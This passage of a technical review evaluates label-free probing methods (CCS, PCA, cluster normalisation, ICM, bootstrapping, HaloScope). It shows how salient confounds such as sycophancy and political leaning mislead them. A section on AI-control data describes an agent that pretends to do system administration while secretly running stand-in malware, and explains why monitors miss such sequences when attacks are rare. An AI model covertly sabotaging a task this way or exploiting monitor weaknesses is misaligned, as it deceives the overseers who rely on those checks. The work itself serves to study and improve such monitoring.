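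Normalisation may not remove the truth signal from real activations as completely as the algebra implies. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and pair-difference PCA still worked when every solution in a training set of mathematics problems was wrong, although ordinary normalisation should have removed the signal in that case too. Both methods did much worse when every solution was correct, as expected. The signal may survive because the gap between true and false varies in size from one problem to the next, and subtracting an average does not remove that variation.

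A user without labels can't measure whether the clusters track the answer, but can read some of the prompts in each cluster. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* also relies on inspection. It tries to list all the directions that differ within pairs, whereas cluster normalisation tries to remove the unwanted ones.

### Random words and stated opinions

Laurito and colleagues repeated Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, mostly on the open model Mistral-7B. They read activations from layer 24 of 32, trained on 70% of each dataset and averaged the results over 50 runs. The table shows percent accuracy with ordinary normalisation (before each arrow) and with cluster normalisation (after it).

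| Prompts | Labelled probe | Pair-difference PCA | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with a random word added | 94 | 51 → 81 | 53 → 77 |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion stated | 85 | 68 → 69 | 56 → 77 |
| Factual claims, plain prompt | 81 | 66 → 66 | 66 → 65 |
| Factual claims, "literal" prompt | 81 | 79 → 79 | 73 → 74 |
| Factual claims, "professor" prompt | 81 | 79 → 79 | 76 → 76 |

Cluster normalisation worked best with random words. PCA closed about 70% of the gap between its original accuracy and the labelled probe's, and CCS closed about 60%. In plots of the principal components, PC1 separated the two added words before normalisation and the reviews' sentiment afterwards, as in the worked example. The repaired probes were still no better than asking the model directly, since Mistral-7B answered 86% of the questions correctly when Laurito and colleagues prompted it without the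 random words.

The results for Alice's opinion are harder to interpret. CCS accuracy improved by 21 points, which Laurito and colleagues attribute to the removal of her opinion. But they report that under ordinary normalisation, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B were close to chance at judging sentiment and only a few tracked Alice's opinion. Most of the near-chance probes must have tracked some other property, so removing her opinion can't fully explain the gain. PCA gained only one point. It was already 68% accurate, which suggests that Alice's opinion did not dominate the pair differences in this model the way it had in Chinchilla.

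Laurito and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B, Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3, reading activations at four depths in each model. With random words, cluster normalisation gave higher accuracy on average at every depth, and usually in individual models too. The advantage was smaller with Alice's opinion.

In Phi-2, cluster normalisation made the probes worse at judging sentiment when the prompt included Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable than the other models, but their prompting results give little support to this. Without Alice's opinion in the prompt, Phi-2 answered 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 51% for Gemma-7B and 50% for Pythia-6.9B, and neither of those models was an outlier.

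### Alice's implied opinion

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result of the experiment in which worked examples show Alice giving wrong answers about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes had predicted Alice's answers. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes predicted the correct answer with either ordinary or cluster normalisation, and none predicted Alice's answer nearly every time. Pair-difference PCA with ordinary normalisation was already 100% accurate on both companies and other topics, so cluster normalisation could not improve on it.

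The model's own answers did change. When Laurito and colleagues prompted the models to continue with Alice's choice, accuracy on questions about companies fell sharply:

| Model | Companies, Alice always correct | Companies, Alice wrong about companies | Other topics, Alice always correct | Other topics, Alice wrong about companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
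| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

So Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer to most questions about companies, while PC1 of its pair differences identified the right one. This is close to what Burns and colleagues hoped label-free methods would achieve, and it did not require clustering. The drop on other topics suggests that the examples partly confused the model and that not all of its errors came from imitating Alice.

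Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely reason for the different results, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B. In their plots, Alice's opinion was not a prominent feature of Mistral-7B's activations.

Clustering by topic would not have removed Alice's opinion even if it had been prominent. Her answer matches the correct one on most topics and is the opposite on companies, so it is a product of correctness and topic, the kind of interaction that remains in the worked example. Within the company cluster, her answers vary as much as the correct answers do, so subtracting the cluster's average does not remove either.

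### Prompt wording and simulated knowledge

The last three rows of the results table come from CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions. The "literal" and "professor" prompts include the same instruction to avoid common myths as in the earlier TruthfulQA experiment. Both prompts made the label-free methods more accurate, and cluster normalisation made almost no difference to any of the results.

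Laurito and colleagues included this experiment to show the limits of their method. They distinguish removing distracting features, which clustering can do, from identifying whose knowledge a probe has found. A prompt can lead a model to simulate a more or less knowledgeable speaker, and cluster normalisation does not separate the model's own knowledge from the simulated speaker's. The professor appears in every prompt in his set, so clustering cannot separate those prompts by his presence. They leave open whether a model's own knowledge, meaning what it can answer under any prompt, differs from simulated knowledge in a way that a probe could use.

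The labelled probe was 81% accurate with all three prompts, so truth was equally easy to read from the activations each time. PCA's accuracy rose from 66% to 79%, close to the labelled probe's. This supports the milder interpretation of the earlier TruthfulQA results, in which the instruction only makes truth more salient. Laurito and colleagues saw a sign of this in their plots, where true and false claims separated slightly more along PC1 with the two longer prompts. They also ran the experiment on TruthfulQA, but accuracy varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

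### A retest on mathematics problems

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested cluster normalisation on Llama 3.1 8B, using GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Each prompt gave a problem, a remark that a professor had given a certain number as the answer, and two solutions, one correct and one incorrect. The professor's number matched one of the solutions, chosen at random. The model then had to judge the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. One member of each contrast pair ended in "True" and the other in "False".

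Canavan and colleagues found that cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve the accuracy of CCS or PCA over ordinary normalisation. They report this in an appendix and did not run the method on their other datasets. They judged the result did not meaningfully change their conclusions about how hard it is to find truth when other features are more salient.

They do not explain why the method failed, but part of the reason may be how the professor's opinion appears in the prompt. In the film-review prompts, the distractor was one of two fixed words, and in the random-word version it was also the token at which Laurito and colleagues read the activation. The professor's number varies between problems, and whether it supports the claim depends on which solution it matches. The pair averages could easily vary more with the subject or length of the problem than with the professor's agreement.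 Clusters based on those properties would mix problems where the professor supports the claim with problems where he does not, as in the last row of the table of clusterings. Normalising them would leave the effect of his opinion in place.

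## Truth competing with political leaning, sycophancy and toxicity

An added word such as "Banana" can seem artificial, so Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on confounds that occur in practice, such as the political leaning of a statement, the toxicity of a comment and agreement with an authority's opinion, a form of sycophancy. They also tested prompting methods, in which a language model labels the data itself and activations are not used. On standard datasets, some of these methods had done nearly as well as training on correct labels.

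### Labels that predict one another

The method from Wen and colleagues that failed on poems about the sun is called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α·P − I

For each example, ICM puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt and records the log probability that the model assigns to that example's label. P is the sum of these log probabilities. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labelled true. The constant α, initially 50, sets the weight of P. Without the penalty for contradictions, labelling every example "true" could score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the others.

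The search starts from about eight examples with random labels. At each step, ICM picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the current set, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises; if U falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, which helps it escape poor early labels. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels. The table gives accuracy in percent on new examples.

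| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| More helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The existing labels are correct answers in the first two rows and single human judgements in the third. The CCS figures use the best layer and sign, but the comparison still favours ICM because CCS trains only a linear probe, while the other two columns involve fine-tuning the model.

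Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that much simpler methods do almost as well. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Random labels can help because the examples still show the task and the answer format. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's own predictions as the labelled examples in the next round of prompting, closed 83% to 100% of the gap when combined with a rule against contradictions.

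Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code, its label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a user without correct labels would not know when to stop. They also point out that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA uses the correct answers to decide which responses must share a label, which leaks information and may inflate the TruthfulQA results.

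ICM and bootstrapping favour salient properties for much the same reason as CCS. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats both methods as searches for the behaviour with the highest joint probability under a pretrained model, and shows that this works when the model's probabilities closely match the process that generated the data. The most likely set of labels may not be the true one. Suppose that, given the labels of the other statements, a model assigns probability 0.95 to each statement's political label and 0.8 to its correct truth label. Over 100 statements, P is 100 × ln 0.95 = −5.1 for the political labels and 100 × ln 0.8 = −22.3 for the truth labels. If neither set contains contradictions, ICM gives the political labels the higher score.

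### The methods compared

Canavan and colleagues assume that a user has unlabelled examples of a hard task and labelled examples of an easy one. The easy examples are statements of the form "x is larger than y" from *The Geometry of Truth*. An easy-to-hard probe is trained only on these statements.

| Method | How it scores a claim | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Log probability of the positive answer minus that of the negative answer | None |
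| Random few-shot prompting | The same, after examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The same, after examples that the model labelled in earlier rounds | None |
| Random probe, CCS, pair-difference PCA | Projection of the pair difference onto one direction | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | The same | Easy task |
| CCS with easy labels | The same, using a direction trained on both losses | Easy task |
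| Ensembles | Weighted sum of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components | None or easy task |
| Ceilings | Few-shot prompting or a probe | Hard task |

They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it is similarly accurate and takes much less compute. All the models were pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, not trained further as assistants, and the experiments with competing properties used the 8-billion-parameter model. They still used correct labels to help choose the layer and sign of the label-free probes, so the results, if anything, overstate how well those probes work.

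### A professor, punctuation and tense

The first test uses the pairs of correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions from the cluster-normalisation retest. Each version of the test adds only one property to these pairs. One version includes the professor's answer, as in the retest. In another, one solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. In a third, one solution is in the past or future tense.

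| Added property | Accuracy of most methods, compared with the unmodified problems |
|---|---|
| Professor's agreement | More than 10 points lower |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Changed tense | Within 2 points |

A method that always copied the professor would be right half the time. If a method that is otherwise 80% accurate copies the professor on a share f of the problems, its accuracy is 80 − 30f percent. A ten-point drop means it copies the professor on a third of the problems.

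Canavan and colleagues attribute the differences to salience, and the design supports this explanation. The problems and methods stay the same, and all three properties are unrelated to correctness and favour each solution equally often. Prevalence is therefore constant in the variance formula, and only the separation D can differ. The professor's opinion presumably changes the activations more than a verb's tense does.

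However, Canavan and colleagues did not measure how much variance each property accounted for. The professor's remark also differs from punctuation and tense because it is evidence about the answer. Someone who could not solve a problem might reasonably trust a professor, so some of the drop may reflect a change in what the model considers true. Comparing punctuation with tense avoids this problem, but the effects there are small.

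### Political leaning and toxicity

In the next two datasets, the confounds are already part of the text. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political stance. The prompt contains either the claim that the statement is factually correct or the claim that it is politically left-wing. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, and the prompt contains either the claim that a comment is toxic or the claim that it is sexually explicit. Without labels, the user can specify the target property only through the wording of the prompt.

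| Dataset | Property in the prompt | Property that most methods returned | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Political leaning | Political leaning | None |
| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political leaning | Ensembles of principal components |
| Civil Comments | Toxicity | Toxicity | None reported |
| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity, or both about equally | Bootstrapped prompting |

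Changing the prompt usually did not change which property the methods found. When the prompt was about factual correctness, even the easy-to-hard probe, trained on true and false number comparisons, agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones.

These methods fail when the prompt names the less salient property, so it is important to compare results across prompts. Someone who tested the methods only on political leaning or toxicity would wrongly conclude that they follow instructions well.

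Political leaning can survive the subtraction within contrast pairs by interacting with the answer word, as "Banana" did for Farquhar and colleagues.

One possible source of this interaction is political bias in the model's judgement of truth. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) studied reward models, whose scores developers use to train other models. Reward models trained on datasets of everyday and scientific facts still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The bias was strongest on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weakest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

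The LIAR results could therefore mean that the methods found the wrong direction, or that they found the model's representation of truth and that representation is biased. Choosing a better direction would help in the first case but not in the second, because any method that faithfully recovers the representation would also recover its bias. A probe trained on labels gives some indication of which explanation applies. If it predicts factual correctness well from the same activations, the information is there and the label-free method missed it.

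### Malicious commands in mostly safe data

Canavan and colleagues also varied prevalence, using sequences of ten shell commands from earlier research on controlling AI agents. In the safe sequences, GPT-4o mini tried to carry out a system administration task. In the malicious ones, it pretended to do so while downloading and running a harmless stand-in for malware. Filtering left 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, and no task appeared in both the training and test sets. The training data were 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

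When 99% or 100% of the training data were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 75%. It reached 87% on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% on the 8-billion-parameter one. On the smaller model, CCS could reach 75% when the training data were balanced.

According to the variance formula, raising the share of safe sequences from 50% to 99% cuts the variance due to maliciousness to about a twenty-fifth, and at 100% that variance is zero. A method trained only on safe sequences can therefore find the right direction only if some of them look more suspicious than others. The easy-to-hard probe avoids this problem because its training data contain no shell commands, so the mix of safe and malicious commands can't affect it.

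In a blog summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues report low performance even on balanced data, so prevalence was not the only obstacle. They attribute the low performance to salient properties such as length. Length can vary a great deal within the safe and malicious groups, but it does little to distinguish them because their lengths are similar overall. A probe could also do better than chance by recognising the style of a weaker model, which wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones.

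Even an AUROC of 87% would mean many false alarms when attacks are rare. If 1% of sequences are malicious, and the scores of malicious and benign sequences are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that catches 80% of attacks produces about 28 false alarms for each attack caught.

### Training only on wrong solutions

Results differed on the maths problems, where Canavan and colleagues showed the model one solution at a time and varied the share of correct solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. When trained only on incorrect solutions, CCS and pair-difference PCA did about as well as with balanced data, or better, but they did much worse when trained only on correct ones.

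The truth signal may survive normalisation because the gap between true and false varies. The asymmetry would follow if the gap varies more among incorrect solutions than among correct ones. Suppose that pair differences along the truth direction are −1 or −5 for incorrect solutions, depending on whether the error is subtle or absurd, and +2.5 or +3.5 for correct ones, with the two values equally common in each group.

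| Training data | Average difference | Variance along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| Half correct, half incorrect | 0 | 11.1 |
| All incorrect | −3 | 4 |
| All correct | +3 | 0.25 |

Subtracting the average from the incorrect solutions leaves −2 for the absurd ones and +2 for the subtle ones, so truth still contributes a variance of 4 and PCA may find it. The correct solutions are nearly alike, so truth contributes a variance of only 0.25 among them. Safe shell commands may also be nearly alike. Canavan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the cases where training on only incorrect solutions worked better than training on balanced data.

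Even a good direction needs a suitable threshold. Canavan and colleagues note in the LessWrong summary *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* that normalisation makes it hard for a classifier to answer "no" to most questions. After normalisation, the differences in a linear probe's scores average zero over the training data. If those differences are roughly symmetric, a probe with its threshold at zero labels about half of the examples malicious, even if only 1% are.

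### Ensembles and easy labelled data

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They combined many probes, hoping that at least some would track truth, and they used easy labelled examples to guide the search.

The consensus-weighted ensembles need no labels. The method adds probes one at a time, reversing a probe's sign unless it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples. This keeps the probes from cancelling each other out, but it does not favor truth. Random probes tend to agree on whatever is most salient, so the consensus may strengthen a confound.

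The second kind of ensemble weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy task:

weight ∝ exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1)

Here, a probe with an AUROC of 95% gets about 90 times (e^4.5) the weight of one at 50%. But if the other 255 probes in an ensemble are at 50%, the good probe gets only 26% of the total weight. Probes along high-variance directions also have larger scores, which gives them more influence than their weights suggest. Canavan and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by rescaling every probe's scores to the same variance, but results on the problems with a professor's opinion got worse. Rescaling may have amplified directions that contained mostly noise.

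The ensembles of principal components were the only methods to avoid political leaning on LIAR, but they did not avoid toxicity on Civil Comments. This difference makes some sense for the ensembles weighted by the easy task, because comparing numbers can help identify components that track factual correctness but has little to do with sexual explicitness. The ensembles made predictions more robust to some confounds, but neither they nor the mixture of CCS with easy labels worked reliably across the tests.

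Easy labelled data help only if the direction they reveal also works on the hard task. Poulis and colleagues' results on negated facts show that success on the easy task does not guarantee this. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but did not detect sycophantic lying. Transfer was much better in base models than in models trained for chat. Canavan and colleagues used only base models, so easy labels might help less with the assistants people use.

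### Failures that go unnoticed

Some questions have no correct answer, and a good method should be unsure about them. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, every method without labels for the hard task was about as confident on the political claims as on the maths, or more confident. CCS mostly separated maths from politics, and bootstrapped prompting labelled all the liberal answers correct.

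Canavan and colleagues describe their datasets as mostly more realistic than earlier ones, but acknowledge that some, including this mixture, remain artificial. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, or models that deliberately interfere with attempts to extract their knowledge. They suggest correcting class imbalance by labeling the training set roughly with a weak classifier and then resampling it, but they did not try this. A salient confound could also cause that classifier to mislabel examples.

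Their main warning is that such failures can go unnoticed. Label-free methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss. There, a user cannot check whether the method has found the target property, and good results on standard benchmarks may give false confidence. In the two exceptions, LIAR and Civil Comments, ensembles of principal components avoided the confound on one dataset and bootstrapped prompting avoided it on the other, but it took labels to tell which method had worked on which dataset.

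## Scoring answers for hallucination by their dominant directions

Most of the methods so far judge statements or answers that a researcher supplies. In ordinary use, a language model writes its own answers, and some are hallucinations, meaning plausible text that is false or unsupported. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) tries to detect these using a collection of the model's own unlabelled answers. It doesn't use contrast pairs, so nothing cancels the effect of the question's topic and wording on the activations. It assumes that the activations of truthful answers lie near the average and that those of hallucinated answers lie far from it along the directions of greatest variance.

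### From unlabelled answers to a classifier

HaloScope has six steps:

1. Give the model each question followed by its own answer, and record the activation at the last token.
2. Subtract the average activation of all the answers.
3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the same directions as PCA and a singular value for each.
4. Compute each answer's SVD score from its projections onto the top k directions.
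5. Label answers that score above a threshold "hallucinated" and the rest "truthful".
6. Train a classifier to predict these pseudo-labels from the activations.

The SVD score of an answer with centred activation f is

score = (1/k) · [σ₁(f·v₁)² + ... + σₖ(f·vₖ)²]

where v₁ to vₖ are the top directions and σ₁ to σₖ are their singular values. A singular value is proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along its direction. A direction with four times the variance of another therefore contributes eight times as much to the average score, so the first few directions usually dominate.

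The classifier is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Once trained, it classifies new answers without the SVD score.

### When hallucinated answers score higher

In slides about the method, Du and colleagues reason that the first principal component will point towards the hallucinations because this maximises the variance. It may not if the answers vary more in some other way, and even a direction that separates hallucinated from truthful answers may not give the hallucinated ones the higher score.

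Consider a score that uses only the top direction, and leave out the constant σ₁. Let p be the prevalence of hallucinations and g the gap between the average hallucinated and average truthful activation, measured along that direction. After centring, hallucinated answers have an average projection of (1 − p)g and truthful ones an average of −pg. The expected square of a projection is the square of its average plus its variance, so the expected scores are

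hallucinated: (1 − p)²g² + s_h²

truthful: p²g² + s_t²

where s_h² and s_t² are the variances within each group along the top direction. Subtracting the second from the first gives

expected score gap = (1 − 2p)g² + (s_h² − s_t²)

If the two groups have equal variance, hallucinated answers score higher on average only when they are the minority. The average scores are expected to be equal when half the answers are hallucinated, and truthful answers score higher when more than half are. If the top direction is perpendicular to the line between the group averages, g is zero and the expected difference in scores depends only on the difference in variance.

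Suppose g is 4 and both groups are bell-shaped with a variance of 1:

| Prevalence of hallucinations | Average projection, hallucinated | Average projection, truthful | Expected score, hallucinated | Expected score, truthful | AUROC of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | −0.4 | 13.96 | 1.16 | 99% |
| 20% | 3.2 | −0.8 | 11.24 | 1.64 | 95% |
| 50% | 2.0 | −2.0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.8 | −3.2 | 1.64 | 11.24 | 5% |

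Before squaring, the projection has an AUROC of 99.8% in every row. Squaring discards which side of the average an answer is on, but it removes the need for labels to choose the direction's sign by assuming that the rarer group is the hallucinated one.

That assumption often fails on question-answering benchmarks. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA, and six of them answered fewer than half correctly.

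The score can also look useful because of a difference in variance that has nothing to do with truth. Suppose answer length has its own direction, and hallucinated and truthful answers have the same average length, but the standard deviation along that direction is 4 for hallucinated answers and 2 for truthful ones. The AUROC is then (2/π)·arctan(4/2), or about 70%. If 20% of answers are hallucinated, the length direction has a variance of 6.4, compared with 3.56 for the direction in the table, so PCA would put length first and the score would flag answers of unusual length.

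The SVD score comes from earlier work on images. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) describes SAL, a method that searches unlabelled images for kinds that a classifier has not seen before. For each image, SAL computes the gradient, which is how much the classifier's error changes with a small change in each weight. The image's score is the square of the gradient's projection onto the top singular vector. Du proves that, under certain conditions, images of unfamiliar kinds score higher on average. In the experiments, these made up 10% of the unlabelled images by default.

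Unlike HaloScope, SAL has a clean set of labelled, familiar images. It subtracts the average gradient of this set, so the average projection is near zero for familiar images and near g for unfamiliar ones. The gap between these averages contributes g² to the expected score gap at any prevalence p. SAL can also use the clean set to choose a threshold, such as one that 95% of familiar images fall below. HaloScope centres on the unlabelled mixture, so the contribution is (1 − 2p)g² and its score can reverse. Du has since applied the same idea to malicious prompts that combine images and text.

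### Results on four question-answering datasets

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, CoQA and TyDiQA-GP. In the last two, the model answers questions about a passage. They set aside a quarter of each dataset for testing and 100 questions for validation, and treated the model's answers to the rest as unlabelled. An answer counted as truthful if its similarity to a reference answer, as scored by the learned metric BLEURT, was above 0.5. The table gives AUROC in percent for LLaMA-2-chat-7B.

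| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 56.77 | 72.13 | 69.45 | 78.45 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.17 | 73.21 | 63.21 | 73.89 |
| CCS on human-written answers | 61.27 | 60.73 | 50.22 | 75.49 |
| CCS on the model's answers | 67.95 | 63.61 | 51.32 | 80.38 |
| HaloScope | 78.64 | 77.40 | 76.42 | 94.04 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely an answer is under the model's own probabilities. Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ.

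A classifier trained on true labels reached an AUROC of 81.04% on TruthfulQA, only 2.4 points above HaloScope. But the test set has about 200 questions, so the standard error of each AUROC is roughly three points. HaloScope scored 76.39% on a different random split. Its AUROC also rose from 75.50% to 78.64% when the number of unlabelled answers increased from 500 to 512, a larger gain than 12 extra answers could plausibly produce. The gap to the labelled classifier could therefore be somewhat larger or smaller than reported, but HaloScope's lead over CCS is too large to be noise.

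On all four datasets, the trained classifier did better than the SVD score alone, and the example with 20% hallucinations suggests why. The score flags answers far from the average on either side, but most of the flagged answers lie on the hallucinated side. A classifier that sees the whole activation can learn which side that is, which in the example would raise the AUROC from 95% towards 99.8%. However, it cannot correct systematic errors in the pseudo-labels, so if the score flags answers of unusual length, the classifier will learn to flag them too.

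Du and colleagues also trained classifiers on pseudo-labels from other scores, choosing the threshold and other settings with the same validation set. On TruthfulQA, this raised the result for semantic entropy from 62.17% to 65.98% and for CCS on the model's answers from 67.95% to 69.13%. Both remained well below HaloScope, so training a classifier does not by itself explain HaloScope's lead, and the SVD score must have supplied better pseudo-labels on these data.

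Du and colleagues also varied the number of directions from one to ten and found that a moderate number worked best. They take this as a sign that hallucinations occupy a small subspace rather than a single direction. Weighting the directions equally instead of by their singular values lowered the AUROC from 78.64% to 77.24% on TruthfulQA and from 94.04% to 90.26% on TyDiQA-GP. Among the top k directions, those with higher variance were therefore somewhat more useful.

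### The role of 100 labelled answers

Du and colleagues use the 100 validation questions, which have reference answers, to choose HaloScope's layer, number of directions and threshold, although they describe the method as requiring no human annotation. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers, so with up to ten directions there are 320 versions of the score to choose from, before counting thresholds.

Because the test questions are separate, this selection does not inflate the reported AUROC as choosing on the test set would. But it does use labels to determine which property the method finds. The 320 scores track different mixtures of properties, and the selection uses the labels to choose one for which high-scoring answers tend to be hallucinated. Someone without labels could not recognise that version.

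Detection depends heavily on the choice of layer, improving from the early layers to roughly layers 8 to 14 and then declining. When Du and colleagues added up the scores from all layers to avoid having to choose one, the AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 78.64% to 65.82%, below the 67.95% for CCS on the same answers. They also compared three places within a layer from which to read activations and used the best one for each model in the main results. For OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta, this choice raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 68.95% to 73.17%.

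A user with 100 labelled answers could also train a probe on them directly, but Du and colleagues do not report that comparison. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, 2025), a follow-up on which Du also worked, explicitly uses a small labelled set to learn a vector. Adding this vector to the activations in a middle layer separates truthful from hallucinated answers in the last layer.

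### Question difficulty and answer length

The dominant directions could track something that often accompanies hallucination, such as question difficulty or answer length, and the original experiments do not rule this out. Du and colleagues scored answers to TruthfulQA questions with the top directions from TriviaQA, then trained a classifier on the resulting pseudo-labels. Its AUROC was 76.26%, close to the 78.64% achieved with TruthfulQA's own directions. The directions are thus not specific to one dataset's topics, but directions that track difficulty or length could transfer between datasets just as well.

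Length is a particular concern because of how Du and colleagues label answers. They repeated the evaluation with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. A correct answer in a long sentence can score poorly against a short reference, because most of its words are not in the reference. If long answers tend to be labeled as hallucinations, a method that detects only length will appear to detect hallucinations. With ROUGE-L labels, HaloScope's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell to 74.16%. The AUROC for perplexity fell from 56.77% to 42.62%, while the AUROC for a method that compares the wording of several sampled answers rose from 55.69% to 67.78%. The definition of a hallucination therefore changed substantially with the similarity measure.

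Roy and colleagues provide indirect evidence that some of the signal comes from the question. They trained probes on labelled examples to predict whether a model's answer to a TriviaQA question would be wrong, using activations from before the answer and after each of its first few tokens. For Pythia-1.4B, the AUROC was 66.3% before the first answer token and 58.0% four tokens into the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 63.0% and 60.1%. Before the answer begins, a probe can only use what the model has computed from the question, such as how obscure its subject is. The evidence is weak, because neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for the seven models tested. These probes also use labels, so the SVD score might behave differently.

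Roy and colleagues also intervened while the models were answering, adding or subtracting the direction between the average activations for right and wrong answers. They tried six strengths on each of the seven models, and none turned a wrong answer into a right one. This would make sense if the direction tracked how unfamiliar a question is, since moving activations along it would not supply the missing fact. But they intervened at only one layer and one token position, so a broader intervention might have worked.

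### The OpenHalDet retest

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares HaloScope with 15 other detectors on newer models. The benchmark covers 17 datasets for tasks including question answering, summarisation, mathematics and code. All detectors score the same answers, which GPT-4o mini labels as correct or hallucinated by comparing them with references.

HaloScope had the lowest average AUROC of all the detectors on both Qwen3 models, at 58.5% on Qwen3-8B and 57.9% on Qwen3-14B. Perplexity, which needs neither labels nor activations, averaged 64.8% and 68.5%. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number averaged 59.5% and 61.8%. The table gives AUROC in percent for the two datasets from the original HaloScope paper on which Li and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B.

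| Method | TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA, Qwen3-14B | TruthfulQA, Llama-3.3-70B | TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe (SAPLMA) | 85.7 | 75.1 | 81.1 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| Perplexity | 63.2 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 75.7 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| CCS | 60.5 | 66.7 | 52.3 | 65.8 | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| HaloScope | 61.0 | 56.1 | 54.4 | 59.4 | 54.0 | 57.0 |

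Li and colleagues also report that HaloScope averages 61.4% on two smaller Llama models. However, the two models' figures are identical to two decimal places on nine of the 17 datasets, which suggests an error. The Qwen3 and 70B results are therefore safer to rely on.

If anything, these low scores overstate the detectors' performance, because Li and colleagues choose the orientation of each detector's scores on the test set. None of the AUROCs they report is below 50%. With about 150 test answers split evenly between correct and hallucinated, a detector that guessed at random would average about 54% under this rule. HaloScope's 54.4% on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B is therefore no better than chance.

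This version of HaloScope also uses more labels than the original. It uses the labels of the training answers, which make up 60% of each dataset, to choose the number of principal components and the threshold. It also uses them to determine whether high or low SVD scores indicate hallucination, which avoids the reversal at high prevalence. The final classifier still trains on pseudo-labels.

OpenHalDet's retest differs from the original HaloScope setup in several ways. HaloScope reads the last token at a layer chosen on validation data, usually in the middle of the model. OpenHalDet averages the activations over the answer's tokens and uses the last layer by default. Park's plots of Llama-3.1-8B show truthful and hallucinated answers to TruthfulQA overlapping heavily in that layer. OpenHalDet also replaces HaloScope's small neural network with logistic regression, a linear classifier. It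 cannot flag answers at both ends of a direction while accepting those in the middle, so it may fail when the SVD score marks both ends as hallucinated. The judge, the models and the answers differ too. Xuefeng Du and Sharon Li worked on both HaloScope and OpenHalDet, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the different results.

A poor choice of layer cannot explain the whole gap, because the labelled probe in the table also uses the last layer by default and reached 75% to 87%. The last layer therefore contained plenty of information about which answers were wrong, but the pseudo-labels from the directions of greatest variance captured little of it.

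## Scoring image-and-text prompts for malicious intent

Vision-language models take both images and text, so a malicious request can be in the text, the image or the combination of the two. *VLMGUARD* (Du, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) applies HaloScope's SVD score to user prompts for these models. The method assumes that malicious prompts lie far from the average along the directions of greatest variance. A 2026 version uses new benchmarks and tests whether the score tracks malice or something else, such as the dataset a prompt came from.

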